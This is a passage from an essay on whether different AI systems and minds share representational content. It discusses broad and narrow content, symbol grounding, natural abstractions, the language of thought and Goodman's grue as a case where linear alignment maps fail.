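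### The same states in different worlds

Even a unique match between two systems' states doesn't determine what those states represent. For example, identical networks whose state is an angle could run in two machines, one that reads a clock and one that reads a compass. A state of 90 degrees would mean three o'clock in the first machine and east in the second. Adding 30 degrees would mean an hour later in the first and a slight turn to the right in the second. Every similarity measure would give a perfect score and the commuting condition would hold exactly, even though the machines represent different things.

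Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its content by resembling what it represents. On this view, relations between representations correspond to the organisation of part of the world (Townsend, 2023). This does not settle whether shared geometry means shared content, because hours and compass directions are both arranged in a circle, so a circular set of representations could resemble either.

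Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about people in 1975. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and her double there could be in the same internal state when they say "water", yet Putnam argued that they refer to different liquids. Philosophers call content broad, or wide, if it depends on the thinker's surroundings in this way, and narrow if it depends only on what is inside the thinker.

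Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, defend narrow content. They find it natural to think that the contents of our thoughts stay the same whatever environment we are in. We also seem to know these contents directly, which would be strange if they depended on chemical facts we might not know. *Ecological content* (1997) argues that psychology can use neither narrow content nor content that depends on the environment, and needs a notion that captures how what is inside the mind and what is outside it interact over time.

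The hypothesis is most plausible if content is narrow, because matching states and operations might then be enough for shared content. If content is broad, researchers also need to know what each system is connected to. This matters for interpretability because a probe trained on the clock machine would distinguish the compass machine's states perfectly but output the wrong labels, such as "three o'clock" when the compass machine faced east.

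### What alignment could do for symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad coined the name "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols come to be about anything. He answered that symbols get their meaning through perception. If he is right, the symbols in a language model trained only on text would be ungrounded.

Ramidi and Scharp think their representational alignment hypothesis suggests another answer. Following Anders Søgaard, they point out that people use words together when they experience the corresponding things together. Someone who describes a hike is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping. Patterns in the world therefore cause patterns in experience, which cause patterns in text, and training turns the patterns in text into distances between vectors. The patterns in photographs and sound recordings have similar causes. According to Ramidi and Scharp, a model's words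 have meaning if they occur together in the right patterns and those patterns have the right causes.

The requirement about causes means that shared geometry alone is not enough for shared content, even on their account. It also gives the intuitive result that the clock and the compass differ in content, because their identical states have different causes.

Ramidi and Scharp apply the idea to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from statistical patterns alone. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not understand instructions for building a coconut catapult, because it has never come across coconuts or catapults. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could embed its own images, search for a transformation that aligns them with the islanders' words,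 and then work out what the words refer to. They say it could even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one.

This would work only if the two sets of embeddings had a unique match and the camera covered enough of what the islanders talk about. Armstrong and colleagues found that, for language models, a linear map is reliable only in the directions along which its training data vary. If the camera were on the seabed and filmed mostly fish, a map fitted to its footage may be useless for talk about coconuts.

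Ramidi and Scharp distinguish their hypothesis from four claims that they attribute to the Platonic representation hypothesis: that the shared structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last and take no position on the others. One of their arguments is that the English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and its Portuguese equivalent lies near "serpente" and "monstro", so the two languages share structure about something that does not exist. Another, from John Locke, is that the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled, so words like "hot" may describe how we experience the world more than how it is.

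Some of the alignment might come from the training methods. Many of them pull matching items together and spread everything else over a sphere, which could make unrelated systems easier to align. Alignment can also be harmful when each source has information that the others lack. In sarcasm, for example, tone of voice can reverse the meaning of the words, and forcing the representations of tone and words to agree could remove that clue.

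### Whether observers choose the abstractions

If systems share content because the world has natural divisions, those divisions should not depend on who is looking. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the prediction that many kinds of cognitive systems will settle on the same summaries. A more detailed objection from the philosophy of physics starts with a gas, the favourite example of those who defend natural divisions. John Wentworth holds that a gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything useful for predicting its later motion, whether the observer is human or alien.

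The objection is that such summaries depend on choices that physics does not dictate. Entropy, for example, counts the microscopic arrangements compatible with what an observer measures. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. The observer has to divide them into cells before counting, and the entropy depends on which cells the observer chooses.

This choice barely weakens Wentworth's claim. For one particle on a line, halving the width of the cells in both position and speed quadruples the number of cells. That adds the same constant to the entropy of every large-scale state, so differences in entropy stay the same. Energy does not depend on the cells. A related objection is that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature. But this arguably supports universality, because the same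 summary works for very different materials.

The choice of what to measure is a more serious problem. Suppose a partition separates two gases in a box, and only the first of two observers can tell the gases apart. After someone removes the partition, the first observer sees the gases mix irreversibly, while the second sees no change. Their summaries differ because their instruments measure different things. The first observer's description can be translated into the second's because it contains everything in it, but the reverse is impossible because the second observer lacks a coordinate that the first uses.

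Systems that learn about the world at different scales may also share less content. Robert Batterman argues in *The Devil in the Details* that physical theories often do not pass smoothly into one another. For example, where light rays bunch together, the theory of rays predicts infinite brightness, while real light forms a pattern of fringes. A learner that knew only about rays would have nothing that corresponds to the fringes. Similarly, a system trained entirely on simulations of quantum physics might never develop our concepts of tables and dogs. This would greatly reduce how much content the hypothesis covers, but would not refute it, because the hypothesis concerns content that both systems hold.

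Current AI systems are a poor test of the objection because their data so heavily reflect human choices. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary photographs record only wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range humans can see, and are usually taken from eye level. Image compression discards details that people tend not to notice. The alignment among models of molecules and proteins described earlier suggests that convergence is not limited to everyday objects. However, people chose those data too, and the study compared the models only with each other, so it does not show whether they share anything with a model trained on photographs.

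Convergence seems to depend on the pressure to save memory as well as on shared data. A learner with enough capacity could memorise its training data without forming any general concepts, and two such learners might have little in common.

### Symbols instead of dimensions

According to Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis, minds share sentence-like structures of symbols rather than a geometry. Thinking consists of operations on these symbols, which combine like words in a sentence. On this view, two people share a thought if their mental sentences have the same structure and the symbols in them have the same content.

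Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for this view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if both thoughts have the same parts in a different order, but a network could in principle have one thought without the other.

On the language-of-thought view, the geometry of the symbols need not matter. For example, ASCII and EBCDIC are two common computer codes that represent letters as numbers. The letter A is 65 in ASCII and 193 in EBCDIC. Adding 128 converts every letter from A to I, but it fails for J, which is 74 in ASCII and 209 in EBCDIC. If one machine stores a sentence in ASCII and another stores it in EBCDIC, they have the same symbols in the same order, and a lookup table translates between them. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would still find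 a mismatch.

Fodor still had to explain what gives a symbol its content. He and Pylyshyn defended an account based purely on causes and reference, in which a symbol is about dogs because it is causally connected to dogs. Piattelli-Palmarini (2020), who wrote a book with Fodor and shares much of his outlook, rejects this account. The causal account works well for the clock and the compass, but it has more trouble with a symbol for dragons, because dragons don't exist and so can't cause anything.

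Networks can store sentence-like structure in vectors. If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), adding them gives (1, 1) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Paul Smolensky proposed giving each role its own set of coordinates. If the lover's coordinates come first and the loved one's second, "John loves Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A linear readout can recover who is in each role. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have some structure of this kind, since researchers could replace its representation of "small" with "hot" without changing the instruction to find an opposite.

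Representing nested clauses this way takes many dimensions. If each clause has two roles and either can contain another clause, five levels of nesting require 32 slots. With ten coordinates per slot, that makes 320 coordinates, and each further level doubles the number. A network can use fewer coordinates by letting the slots overlap, but it will then make errors. So if thoughts are built like sentences, a few coordinates may be enough for individual concepts but not for whole thoughts. Both accounts could be partly right, with a low-dimensional space for the concepts and a shared way of combining them.

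### Radically different kinds of thinking

Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking that cannot be translated into our own. If we could not interpret anything a creature said or did, we would have no reason to believe it was thinking. His argument is strongest against complete failures of translation. A creature could share our concepts of food and danger, which would be enough for us to recognise it as a thinker, and still have many concepts we lack.

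Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, discusses how we might find out whether another mind shares our concepts. We could ask, but this works only if the other party is honest, has a language and already roughly shares our concepts. Otherwise we have to infer its concepts from behaviour, as we do with dogs, and the results are often ambiguous. For AI systems, interpretability might let us examine the concepts directly, although Del Rivo warns that this could be too difficult or even incoherent.

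An alignment map is not suited to finding alien concepts on its own, because it keeps only what two systems share. Researchers would have to examine what it discards. A part of a system's state would be a candidate for an alien concept if it had no counterpart in ours and altering it changed the system's behaviour.

Some alien concepts would leave nothing over. Ramidi and Scharp describe one that Nelson Goodman invented. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose one system stores colour as $c$, with 1 for green and −1 for blue, and time as $t$, with 1 for before 2050 and −1 for later. A second system stores $t$ and, in place of colour, the product

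$$g=c\,t,$$

which is 1 for grue things. Each system can work out what the other knows, since $c=g\,t$, but no linear map gives $g$ from $c$ and $t$. Until 2050, however, $t$ is always 1, so $g$ equals $c$ for every object that anyone has observed. A map fitted on all the data available today would translate "green" as "grue" without a single error, and it would fail on the first emerald discovered in 2050.
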